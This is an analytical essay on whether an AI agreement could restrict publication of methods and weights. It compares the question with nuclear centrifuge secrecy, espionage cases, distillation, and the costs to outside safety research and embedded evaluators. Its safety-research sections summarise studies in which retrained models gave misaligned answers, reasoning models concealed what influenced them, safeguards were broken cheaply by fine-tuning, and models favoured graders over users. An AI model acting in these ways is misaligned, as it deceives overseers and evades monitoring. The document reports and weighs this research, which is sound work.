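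Better training methods could let a covert program use fewer chips, much as centrifuges reduced the size of a secret enrichment plant. The older process, gaseous diffusion, needed hundreds or even thousands of megawatts of electricity. According to the National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012), American analysts calculated in 1960 that a small centrifuge plant would need four megawatts and fit in a modest-sized building. They thought it would be hard to find, especially in an industrial country.

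Jesse Beams, a physicist at the University of Virginia, could not get centrifuges to run reliably, and the United States bomb project dropped them in 1944. Two prisoners in the Soviet Union, the German physicist Max Steenbeck and the Austrian Gernot Zippe, later solved the problem with three changes that *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012) describes as fairly simple. They balanced the rotor on the tip of a needle, held it loosely so that it could find its own axis, and drove it with electromagnetic fields.

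The Soviet authorities let Zippe go in 1956. By 1958 he was rebuilding the machine at the University of Virginia with funding from the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge of American nuclear work. His progress reports were unclassified and included diagrams and photographs.

In 1960 the commission decided this had been a mistake. The American government could classify work at home, but West Germany had the most advanced program outside the Soviet bloc, and its universities and companies were publishing their results. Burr (2015), an analyst at the National Security Archive, used declassified records to reconstruct the talks that followed. American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July 1960 and found more support for secrecy than they expected. Britain had already classified its research. The West Germans explained that they could not legally classify theirs if British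 or Dutch work stayed open, so each government's decision depended on the others'. By early 1961 all four governments had joined an unwritten "gentlemen's agreement" to keep new centrifuge research secret.

Many of those involved doubted secrecy would work. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch research, pointed out that the Germans had already published widely on gas flow and cascades, though he thought some unpublished know-how might still be worth protecting. British officials believed a country could already use the open literature to make bomb material, if inefficiently. Wilhelm Groth, a leading German centrifuge scientist, considered secrecy a bit late and feared it would discourage research and investment. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress that controlling the secret might be almost impossible but was "worth trying".

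The negotiations themselves drew attention to the centrifuge. Somebody leaked the confidential talks to a trade publication, and on 11 October 1960 *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* both ran front-page stories about a cheaper route to the bomb. Burr thinks the coverage made the technology's potential better known around the world. TIME's *Atoms at Retail* reported that no expert believed governments could regulate the knowledge away. Readers of these stories learned more about what to look for than Flyorov had learned from the absence of papers in journals.

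The American classification guide would have been even more useful to a rival. It listed the subjects to keep secret, including any centrifuge whose rim moved at 400 metres a second or faster, at a time when the best West German machine reached about 300. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have to write a similar guide, because reviewers can't apply a rule they haven't seen. A detailed list of restricted methods would be among the first documents a covert program tried to steal, and in a joint body every party would have a copy.

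### Khan and the value of blueprints

The secrecy agreement had lasted about 15 years when one insider defeated it. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole centrifuge designs from the Dutch plant of Urenco, the company that Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had set up to enrich uranium. Within a few years Pakistan was building a secret enrichment plant at Kahuta, and Khan's network later supplied Iran and North Korea.

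Burr stresses that Khan and his associates needed equipment as well as blueprints, and had to build secret networks to buy it abroad, which gave Western governments chances to notice and obstruct them. An AI program would need to make fewer purchases once it had its chips.

American analysts tried to estimate how much time this kind of knowledge saved. In 1964 Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, considered how long various countries would take to build a small secret plant that could supply a nuclear weapon:

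| Type of country | Without knowledge of American work | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced industrial, such as Sweden or Japan | 8 years | 5 years |
| Partly industrial, such as Brazil or India | 9 years | 7 years |
| Little industry, such as Egypt or Peru | Could not do it alone | 9 years, with foreign advisers and imported equipment |

These are forecasts by engineers, and the company's own estimates had changed a lot since 1960. But the forecasts suggest that American know-how saved two or three years, about the same as Khariton's estimate for the stolen bomb plans. Advanced countries gained more from it than countries with less industry, presumably because they could make better use of what they learned. By the same reasoning, a covert program run by a state with an experienced AI industry would gain the most from stolen methods, and such a state is also the most likely to have good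 spies.

The Union Carbide team also provides a rough experiment. With Zippe's design to work from, no more than 15 people learned to make all the parts and got a cascade running at 80% efficiency within 15 months. Beams had failed to make the machine reliable in several years of wartime work, even though the bomb project initially gave centrifuges nearly four times as much money as gaseous diffusion. Better materials from missile programs may explain some of the difference. Still, Wellerstein quotes R. Scott Kemp, later a professor of nuclear science and engineering at MIT, as finding that the necessary engineering ideas all predated the bomb project. A well-funded team of experts missed these simple ideas, so rediscovery can take a long time even when the answer is short.

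### Countries that built centrifuges by themselves

Kemp (2014) makes the strongest historical case against relying on secrecy in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*. He studied centrifuge development in 20 countries and concluded that almost any state can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or export-controlled equipment. Secret studies by the American and British governments had reached similar conclusions.

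Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that Kemp examined 21 programs and that 14 countries succeeded with only minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts 13 of 20 states that built enrichment facilities without outside help. By either count, about two-thirds of the countries succeeded without help from someone like Khan. Kemp thinks limited access to technology held countries back at first but stopped doing so in the 1970s and 1980s. The basic centrifuge had stayed the same while ordinary industry improved, until most countries could make one.

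The same thing could happen to an AI agreement that tries to hold back a fixed capability. If chips and general programming skills keep improving outside its control, each withheld method will matter less over time.

Kemp does not want to abolish controls, however. He accepts that they force countries to spend time solving problems on their own, and that they limit the spread of more powerful centrifuges. He also thinks they helped hold back Libya and Iraq, whose governments struggled to organise research. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the International Atomic Energy Agency, agrees with Kemp that controls are a temporary hurdle and that lasting protection has to come from politics. He notes that only nine members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty are known or suspected to have worked on nuclear technology in secret after joining, and seven of them stopped well short of a weapon.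 If that is right, the treaty worked mainly because few governments wanted to cheat, and controls on technology gave diplomats time to deal with those that did.

Kemp's evidence is weaker against publication restraint than against controls on equipment. A country that built centrifuges "without outside help" could still read Zippe's reports, which were circulating before anyone tried to classify the subject. Mahdi Obeidi, who ran Iraq's centrifuge program, says he got his copy from an Italian on the original mailing list. Australia's program had three to six researchers in its first three years. Such cases show that a small team can do a lot with published engineering, which is a reason to withhold it early, but we can't tell from them how these teams would have done if the three key changes had stayed secret from the start.

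Secrecy seems to have protected later improvements better. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that Urenco's early machines produced at most one unit of enrichment work a year, and that by 2004 its best were approaching 100. Most of the countries in Kemp's study built the basic machine rather than the advanced ones. But a few hundred or a few thousand basic machines are enough for a bomb. Whether old methods would be enough for an AI program depends on how far its target exceeds what people could already do when the restraint began.

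### What East Germany gained from spying

The atomic cases concern a few famous spies. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson, 2020) examines a much larger operation. East Germany's foreign intelligence service, part of the Stasi, kept a database of the information its informants sent home. Glitz and Meyersson matched reports from 1970 to 1989 to industries and compared the flow of information into each industry with changes in the productivity gap between East and West Germany in that industry.

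They measured that gap with total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. In industries that received more stolen information, East German productivity caught up with West Germany's faster, or fell behind more slowly. The result held when they allowed for other ways technology could have reached the East. They estimate that without espionage, the average gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger.

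This is good evidence that theft can work across an entire economy, but also that it has limits. After two decades of intensive spying on a neighbour that spoke the same language, East Germany was still far less productive than West Germany. Bad management and shortages presumably prevented factories from using much of what the spies collected. A small AI program with good researchers might waste less of what it stole.

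Most of the gains came from a few high-quality pieces of information, which fits the idea of guarding a short list of methods very closely. The gains were larger in industries already close to the West German level. Like Union Carbide's estimates, this suggests that capable rivals benefit most from theft.

Glitz and Meyersson also found signs that espionage displaced East Germany's own research and development. A covert AI program that relied on stolen methods might also do less research of its own, since it would have few chips to spare for experiments. Spying could therefore speed up the program while the parties' research continued, but leave it in a weaker position if they later halted that research or caught the spy.

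### Why a method is harder to guard than weights

Kimi K3 has more than 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, a model with exactly 2 trillion parameters fills 2 terabytes. If a laboratory limited all data leaving the computers that held the model to 10 megabits a second, a thief using the whole connection would need more than 18 days to get it out. A three-kilobyte note explaining a new training method would take less than three thousandths of a second to send over the same connection.

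Laboratories have begun to use the large size of model weights to protect them from theft. In May 2025 Anthropic announced that it was limiting the rate at which data could leave the systems storing its weights, so that a large transfer would take longer and be easier to spot. Such a limit would not stop an engineer from explaining a method in conversation.

More people also need to know a method than need to hold the weights. Staff can use a model through an internal service without copying it, but the engineers who train it have to know the method. They remember it when they change jobs, and their old laboratory can't easily tell whether the new employer's researchers had the same idea independently. Scher suggests monitoring software on researchers' devices, or secure rooms where they may not bring their phones. These measures could catch somebody copying files, but not somebody who remembers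 an idea.

But few methods can be reproduced from a one-sentence description. A laboratory's full training recipe includes data, settings, code for running thousands of chips together, and knowledge of what went wrong last time. Kistemaker had made the same point about centrifuges. A spy may therefore have to take many documents, which is more like stealing weights. The least protected secrets are short corrections to a common mistake, such as advice on how to divide computation between a bigger model and more data.

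### Theft and distillation at AI laboratories

In January 2026, in the clearest criminal case so far, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. According to prosecutors, Ding began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022, eventually more than 1,000 of them, while secretly working with technology companies in China. He copied text into a note-taking app on his work laptop and turned the notes into PDFs, which helped him avoid detection. The documents mostly described the chips and software in Google's AI data centres.

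Google did not discover the scheme until late 2023, more than a year and a half after it began. Given the leak lags that seem plausible for AI, a thief could do most of the damage in that time. Employees who took only what they could remember would also leave much less evidence than Ding, who left a trail of uploads.

Laboratories don't claim to be safe from the best state hackers. Anthropic, for example, said that the stronger security it introduced in May 2025 was not meant to stop them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways of stealing weights and concluded that no laboratory could yet withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable governments. In 2026, Scher still considered company security unlikely to hold against a well-resourced state. He added that the methods a state steals might lag behind the frontier, and that the state would have its own reasons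 to keep them from spreading further.

Better security also makes it harder for governments to monitor one another's AI projects. Barnett and Scher describe a world without an agreement in which countries restrain one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. This deterrence works only if security is good enough to keep out criminals but weak enough for governments to see one another's progress. An agreement with inspections would depend less on spying, but intelligence agencies would still have to search for covert programs, and the techniques that protect legitimate laboratories' secrets would also help to hide those programs. The parties could reduce this problem by giving inspectors access that outsiders don't have.

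Distillation lets rivals copy a model's abilities without access to the laboratory that built it. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, which it said redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. OpenAI made a similar complaint about DeepSeek to a congressional committee that month, and the White House's accusation against Moonshot followed in July.

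If these accounts are accurate, distillation brings new abilities to rivals much faster than atomic espionage did. But it copies what a model can do, not the methods behind it. The rival still needs a reasonably good model to start from, and must keep returning for more data as the original improves. It also has to send millions of requests to a company that is looking for unusual patterns, and Anthropic says it caught MiniMax while the campaign was still under way. A covert program would take a bigger risk than MiniMax, which was already a well-known company. It would probably prefer to distil an open-weight model on its own chips, where nobody else could see the requests. Publication restraint does not prevent distillation from products on sale unless the parties also control access to them, but a ban on releasing weights would force the program to distil from those products, where companies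 can monitor the requests.

### Reading compared with stealing

Researchers in an AI program can get a whole method at once from a published paper, usually with evidence that it works and sometimes with code. Theft is slower and less complete, and the risk of getting caught matters more for a program that needs a steady supply of new methods than for one that needs a single secret.

Risks that look small for one theft add up quickly when a program has to steal many methods. As an invented example, suppose each attempt to steal a method has a 40% chance of success, a 10% chance of exposing the program, and a 50% chance of failing without consequences. A program that keeps trying has an 80% chance of getting the method before it is exposed. If it needs ten methods and has to steal each one separately, its chance of getting them all without exposure is only 11%.

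A well-placed insider can avoid much of this risk. Fuchs passed on many secrets from a single position, and an engineer with access to a laboratory's main code could do the same. Laboratories can reduce the danger by dividing up their work so that few people know all of it. Companies dislike this because researchers who can't talk freely make slower progress. Parties to an agreement that limits frontier AI should mind slower progress less, at least in research on making models more capable.

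Catching a thief also helps only if it happens in time and somebody acts on it. Britain arrested Fuchs in 1950, after the Soviet test. Western governments knew enough about Pakistan's program to try to slow it, but according to the National Security Archive, the American effort was half-hearted because Cold War priorities came first. An AI agreement could improve on this by treating the theft of restricted methods as evidence of a possible covert program and specifying in advance which inspections would follow.

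It could also make recruiting spies more dangerous. Scher suggests sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a covert program, and rewards for people who report a real one. He models the rewards on an American scheme for financial whistleblowers, which pays them 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Downloading a published paper carries neither risk, but an engineer whom a covert program tried to recruit would have to wonder whether the offer was genuine, and the recruiter would have to wonder whether the engineer would report the program for the reward.

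## The cost to open safety research

Limiting publication would keep methods and weights from covert programs, but also from researchers at universities, nonprofits and government institutes who look for faults in AI systems. For many of their experiments, they need to download a model and study its internals.

### What researchers do with weights

Researchers who have a model's weights can record the calculations between the text that goes in and the text that comes out, which a chat interface doesn't show. Qwen2.5-14B, which Alibaba released in 2024, passes each word or piece of a word through 48 layers of calculation, and each layer produces 5,120 numbers, known as activations. Researchers can run the model on true and false statements and look for a pattern in the activations that separates the two. They can then add or remove the pattern and see whether the model's answers change, which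 is a much better test of what causes the answers than asking the model to explain itself.

Weights also let researchers retrain a model. They may train it on harmful examples to see how easily this removes its safeguards, or deliberately give it a fault to practise detecting one. Some companies sell retraining as a service and keep the weights. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service to break the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But customers can't see what changed inside the model, and the company decides which training data to accept.

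Downloaded weights stay the same, so other teams can repeat an experiment years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a hosted model at any time. In March 2023 OpenAI gave three days' notice that it would end access to Codex, a code-writing model that around a hundred papers had used. It restored access for researchers after they complained.

Researchers need published methods to learn which step of training caused a fault in a model. They can find the fault in the finished model, but to identify the cause they have to repeat the training with the suspected step changed.

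### Would older models have been enough?

Researchers would keep the models they already have under a ban on releases, so safety research would lose only what it could have learned from newer ones. Some well-known results from 2025 give an idea of how much that might be.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) retrained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. When asked a set of unrelated questions, the model then gave alarming answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. Because the team had used OpenAI's retraining service, it could not examine the model's internals to find the cause. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) studied the same effect in open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, which they retrained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice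 and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the answers were then misaligned, compared with 6% in an earlier open-weight version of the experiment, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. In a companion paper, the group found a pattern in one retrained model's activations that was associated with the bad behaviour. Removing that pattern largely suppressed the behaviour, even in models retrained on other kinds of bad advice.

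Older models worked very well here. Qwen2.5 was nine months old, and a model with half a billion parameters was far from the frontier. But researchers first found the effect in a strong closed model, and it was weak enough when first seen in an open model that a team with only open models might have missed it.

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), asked whether a developer could release a model that stays ignorant of biological weapons. The team filtered documents on dangerous biology out of the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They then tried to teach the models the missing material with up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens, or pieces of words. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models whose safeguards had come after training, and did about as well as unfiltered models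 on other subjects. (They could still use dangerous information that somebody supplied in a prompt.)

The team could not have used any released model, because the safeguard goes in at the start of training. It needed a public recipe and enough chips to train its own models. Each took about 550 billion tokens of training, or roughly 2 × 10²² FLOP, just above the level at which monitoring begins in MIRI's draft. American and Chinese inspectors would therefore have had to approve an academic experiment on safer open models. They probably would have, but the team would have had to wait.

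The third result did depend on a new release, and a team limited to the open models of 2023 could not have produced it. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint at the answer, such as a note claiming that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. This is worrying for developers who hope to catch a misbehaving model by reading its reasoning. DeepSeek had released R1 only a few months earlier, and OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model.

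Older weights therefore seem good enough for studying how a known fault works, but poor for finding faults in a new kind of model. However, three results are a small and biased sample. Outside researchers choose questions they can answer with the models they have, so their published work makes those models look more adequate than they are.

### Why safety work is hard to exempt

The parties could try to exempt safety research from restraint, but some of it also makes models more capable. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers developed it largely to make AI systems do what people want. In OpenAI's tests in 2022, raters preferred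 the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. Such a method would be very useful to a covert program with few chips.

To find out whether a model is dangerous, evaluators have to draw out its best performance, and the techniques for doing so can also make it more useful. One such technique, telling a model to think step by step, raised scores on many tasks, and some developers have since built it into their products. Bucknall and colleagues add that anyone who wants a dangerous ability can use a good test of it to measure their progress.

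An exemption would also invite abuse, since a laboratory that wanted to publish a better training method could call it a safety method. Reviewers would need the method's details to judge its effect on capability. If they approved the exemption but withheld those details, outsiders would have to trust their judgment.

Company redactions have already kept safety evidence from the public. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, openly states its main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together. In its *Review of the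 "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. An outsider would probably need some of the private data that METR saw to settle that question.

If the parties fear that somebody will build a system that escapes human control, they should also want even covert programs to have safety methods that could prevent it. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic's strategy always relied on other companies adopting the safety methods it published. But a more controllable system is also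 more useful to whoever controls it, and a program that trusts its safeguards may push development further than it otherwise would. Parties that mainly fear a rival's power would therefore publish less of this work than parties that mainly fear accidents.

### What rival states could share

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation in each area of safety research would advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm. They conclude that rivals could cooperate most easily on verification and on common protocols, such as standards for reporting incidents, and less easily on shared infrastructure and evaluation methods.

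Verification research is relatively safe to share because verification usually confirms a developer's existing claim, such as how much computation a training run used, which does little to help anyone build a better model. Inspectors could still learn other secrets while in a data centre. The Open Skies Treaty addressed a similar concern by allowing surveillance flights only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. A partner might also hide a flaw in a jointly designed tool and later use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. If an agreement classified its verification research, fewer people could look for these flaws, and cheating would be easier.

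The risk of collaborating with rivals on evaluations depends on what is being tested. Rivals can safely work together on testing whether a model spreads false or biased content, but testing its skill at cyberattacks may require each side to describe its own defences. Sharing infrastructure is risky because the same chips and software work as well for capability research as for safety research.

These are reasoned judgments, not measurements, and the paper does not compare the benefits of the different areas. It also considers cooperation between known partners and does not ask what would happen if the results became public. Extended to publication restraint, its reasoning suggests something like this:

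| Treatment | Examples | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | Tools that verify computation, standard definitions of an AI incident, tests for false or biased content, data filtering of the kind in *Deep Ignorance* | Little help in building a stronger model, and outsiders can find flaws |
| Share among parties | Results of tests for dangerous abilities, detailed incident reports, ways in which models have evaded monitoring | Other governments need the warning, but a public account could guide an attacker |
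| Withhold | Techniques that draw out much better performance, training methods that make models both more obedient and far more capable, detailed tests of weapons skills | A covert program could use them directly |

The option in the middle row protects secrets from criminals and non-parties, but not from a party with a covert program of its own. It also works only if governments can build a channel that passes sensitive research to the right people and nobody else. The United States tried to build one for two influenza papers and failed.

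### The influenza papers of 2011

H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. That year two teams altered the virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison sent its paper to *Nature*.

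The American government had helped pay for both projects, and it asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The recommendation was not binding, but the journals were willing to consider it if the government found a way to give the full versions to people with a legitimate need, including health officials in countries with infected poultry, who wanted to know which mutations to look for.

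The government did not find a workable way to share the details only with approved recipients. Somebody would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries and stop recipients from passing the details on. Agreeing to withhold the details might also have removed them from the American export exemption for research meant for publication, and freedom of information law might have required government offices to release their copies. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization concluded that nobody could set up such a system quickly, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. Leading influenza laboratories had by then agreed to pause this kind of experiment, initially for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year.

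In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. The Dutch government required Fouchier to apply for an export licence before sending his final version abroad, and granted it. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The missing channel was only one reason for the reversal. The researchers had also explained their results more clearly, and most members now thought the papers less useful to an attacker, and more useful for monitoring wild strains, than they had in December. Still, without a channel the board could not choose the option it had originally wanted, and had to decide between full publication and suppression.

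An AI agreement would have some advantages over the influenza board. The Research Controls division in MIRI's draft would already exist when a difficult paper arrived, and the parties could settle the export rules in advance. But the division would link governments, while most people who could use a withheld safety paper work at universities. The parties would need a list of cleared researchers and a way to add a doctoral student in Nairobi or São Paulo to it within weeks. The influenza board also had only two papers to deal with.

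### Access without the weights

A laboratory can give outside researchers more than chat access without releasing its weights. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it received access to the final version, another version without the usual safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. Chen and Benton's experiment would have been possible with that access. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

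Ordinary customers get less access, and safeguards increasingly block legitimate research. *Model access for third-parties* (2026), a July LessWrong post, predicted that safeguards would be a minor problem for outside researchers. Several such researchers disagreed in the comments. One said that filters against cyberattacks had become a huge issue for work on containing untrustworthy models. Another said that Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deception, had no access to a version of Anthropic's Fable without filters on AI research. A METR employee wrote that being constantly subject to those filters would be "pretty bad" for measuring AI's research skills. Researchers at laboratories may work without such filters, so outsiders can fall behind even when both use the same model.

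Reading activations or retraining a model requires deeper access, and the same discussion treats these as the most important tools for people who study models rather than use them. A laboratory could run outsiders' experiments on its own servers and send back the results, but the results could reveal the weights. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the entire final layer of two small OpenAI models from their answers to ordinary paid requests, for under $20. That is a small part of a model, but a service that revealed activations from every layer would presumably leak the weights much faster, so the laboratory would have to limit how much data each researcher could receive.

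Gomes is more hopeful about hardware. Some processors have a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, and a laboratory could send a university a model inside one. Most such systems still rely on general-purpose processors, and graphics chips ran models about 12 times faster in one test. The inner workings of a sealed model would also be hard to study, because the seal is meant to hide the numbers that a safety researcher wants to see.

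### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A laboratory can also let outsiders in. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release is too late, because companies use their models internally long before then, and recent incidents began early in development. Much of the danger also depends on a company's monitoring and procedures, which nobody can study by questioning the model.

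On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that it cannot veto METR's conclusions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and narrower rights to publish.

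A month later OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the assessors. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access in September, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but thinks the terms fall short of the promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

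| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like, for six people | Within an agreed scope, for six people over four months | A handful of models and selected records, over six weeks |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
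| Other limits on publishing | No veto over conclusions | Nothing from conversations with staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Can say publicly how the limits affected its findings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. At Anthropic, METR's October assessment came out on 5 November, so redaction has mattered more there than delay. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so at least one body with authority over the company will see them. The parties to an agreement could similarly require assessors to give unredacted findings to the joint technical body.

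The last row of the table is more valuable than it looks, because readers who know that most of the best evidence is missing can trust a conclusion less and press the company to explain itself, although they still can't check the conclusion.

These arrangements exclude almost all outside researchers. At most a few dozen people will work inside the two companies, on questions they have agreed with those companies, and OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team. Goodfire, which studies models' internals, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. A student with an odd idea could not take part, nor could a critic whom neither company would invite. Turner and Soligo's group, by contrast, could download Qwen2.5 and train it on bad medical advice without anyone's permission, because the model's weights were public.

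### Safety research with and without a halt

One argument against closed models is that too few people can study them. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo (2025) expects that if a company builds human-level AI in secret, only a few dozen people will be responsible for judging whether it is trustworthy, and they will probably get it wrong. He wants companies to give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally. He thinks this and similar measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the problem. He would not give terrorists the weights, so his argument is compatible with a ban on releasing weights, provided that companies give outside researchers far more access than Anthropic or OpenAI has offered.

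Gomes argues that restricting open weights without a supervised alternative moves activity to places where nobody can watch it. His evidence includes a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using forbidden AI tools. This evidence shows that people get round restrictions on things they want, but it is less persuasive about safety researchers, who have to publish their work and explain which model they used. Most of them would probably continue using older open models.

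Whether that is good enough depends on what else the parties agree to. Under a halt, safety work could continue on existing models, and those models would not go out of date. Since open weights trail the best closed ones by only months, outsiders would permanently have something close to the most capable systems. Some safety experiments would also fit well within the limit on further training in MIRI's draft. Retraining a model with 14 billion parameters on ten million tokens of bad advice, for example, takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of that limit. Researchers would also have time to understand one generation of models before the next arrived, which they have never had.

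This reply is weak because a halt is supposed to end, and some faults may appear only in models that nobody has trained yet. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions joint work with OpenAI which found that, as reinforcement learning went on, models increasingly favoured what their graders wanted over what users or OpenAI's leaders wanted. The researchers needed versions of a model from different stages of training to see this. Old public weights could help them develop the test, but somebody would eventually have to train a stronger model under supervision and run the test on it. Amodei rejects a halt as infeasible and undesirable, and would rather slow development while evaluators watch from inside.

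If the parties keep developing AI in secret, the harm to outside research grows every year. After three years without new releases, a university would be studying models three years behind the ones in use. It might also never have seen the most important kind of model, as would have happened with reasoning models if DeepSeek had not released R1. Delayed release of old weights would narrow the gap but not close it. A secrecy rule without a halt would need a much larger system of outside access than a halt would, and the parties should have it running before the releases stop.

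## Access for allies and other states

Governments outside the United States and China will judge limits on publishing largely by what they lose. Their ministries, companies and universities build on models that anyone can download, and few of them could make replacements of similar quality. The parties have to decide which states may share restricted methods and weights, and what to offer the rest.

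A state given access to the restricted methods and weights stands to lose that access if it cheats. But including it also adds laboratories, officials and contractors that could leak them, and the risk rises quickly with the number of holders. An excluded state can't leak them, but it has more reason to build its own program.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that sharing methods with a country adds five percentage points to the chance that the methods reach a covert program within ten years. If sharing also cuts the chance that the country starts its own secret program from 20% to 5%, the parties probably gain. If that chance was only 1% to begin with, because the country has so few chips and researchers, the parties lose. By this reasoning, the parties would share most with the countries most able to develop the methods themselves. Other countries would notice that they could gain access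 by starting a program. Something like this happened with nuclear weapons. The United States largely stopped sharing its research with Britain in 1946 and agreed to broad cooperation again in 1958, after Britain had built its own bombs.

### How Britain was let in, shut out and let back in

In 1941 British scientists were ahead of the Americans in atomic bomb research. Their report that a uranium bomb was feasible helped persuade the United States to start a large project, but the British responded coolly when American officials proposed a joint effort. By the end of 1942 the Americans had overtaken them, saw little more to gain from sharing, and restricted the exchange of information.

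Churchill pressed Roosevelt to restore Britain's access to American atomic research, and in August 1943 they signed the Quebec Agreement. Each government promised never to use the bomb against the other, and to get the other's consent before using it against anyone else or giving information about it to third parties. Churchill let the president decide what commercial benefits Britain would receive after the war. About two dozen scientists from Britain, including Klaus Fuchs, then joined Los Alamos.

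The rule on third parties soon led to a quarrel over France. Two of Joliot-Curie's collaborators, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski, had fled to Britain in 1940 with most of the world's heavy water, and the British government had made them promises about French patents. Halban and several other French scientists later worked at an Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal. In July 1944, three of these scientists told General de Gaulle about the bomb when he visited Ottawa. That November, with British approval, Halban went to liberated Paris and outlined the work to Joliot-Curie. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, was furious and considered this a breach of the agreement.

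Britain had promised to keep from France some knowledge that French scientists had brought to Britain. An AI agreement would face the same difficulty because frontier laboratories recruit from many countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a rule that kept its methods from the British government would be hard to justify and even harder to enforce.

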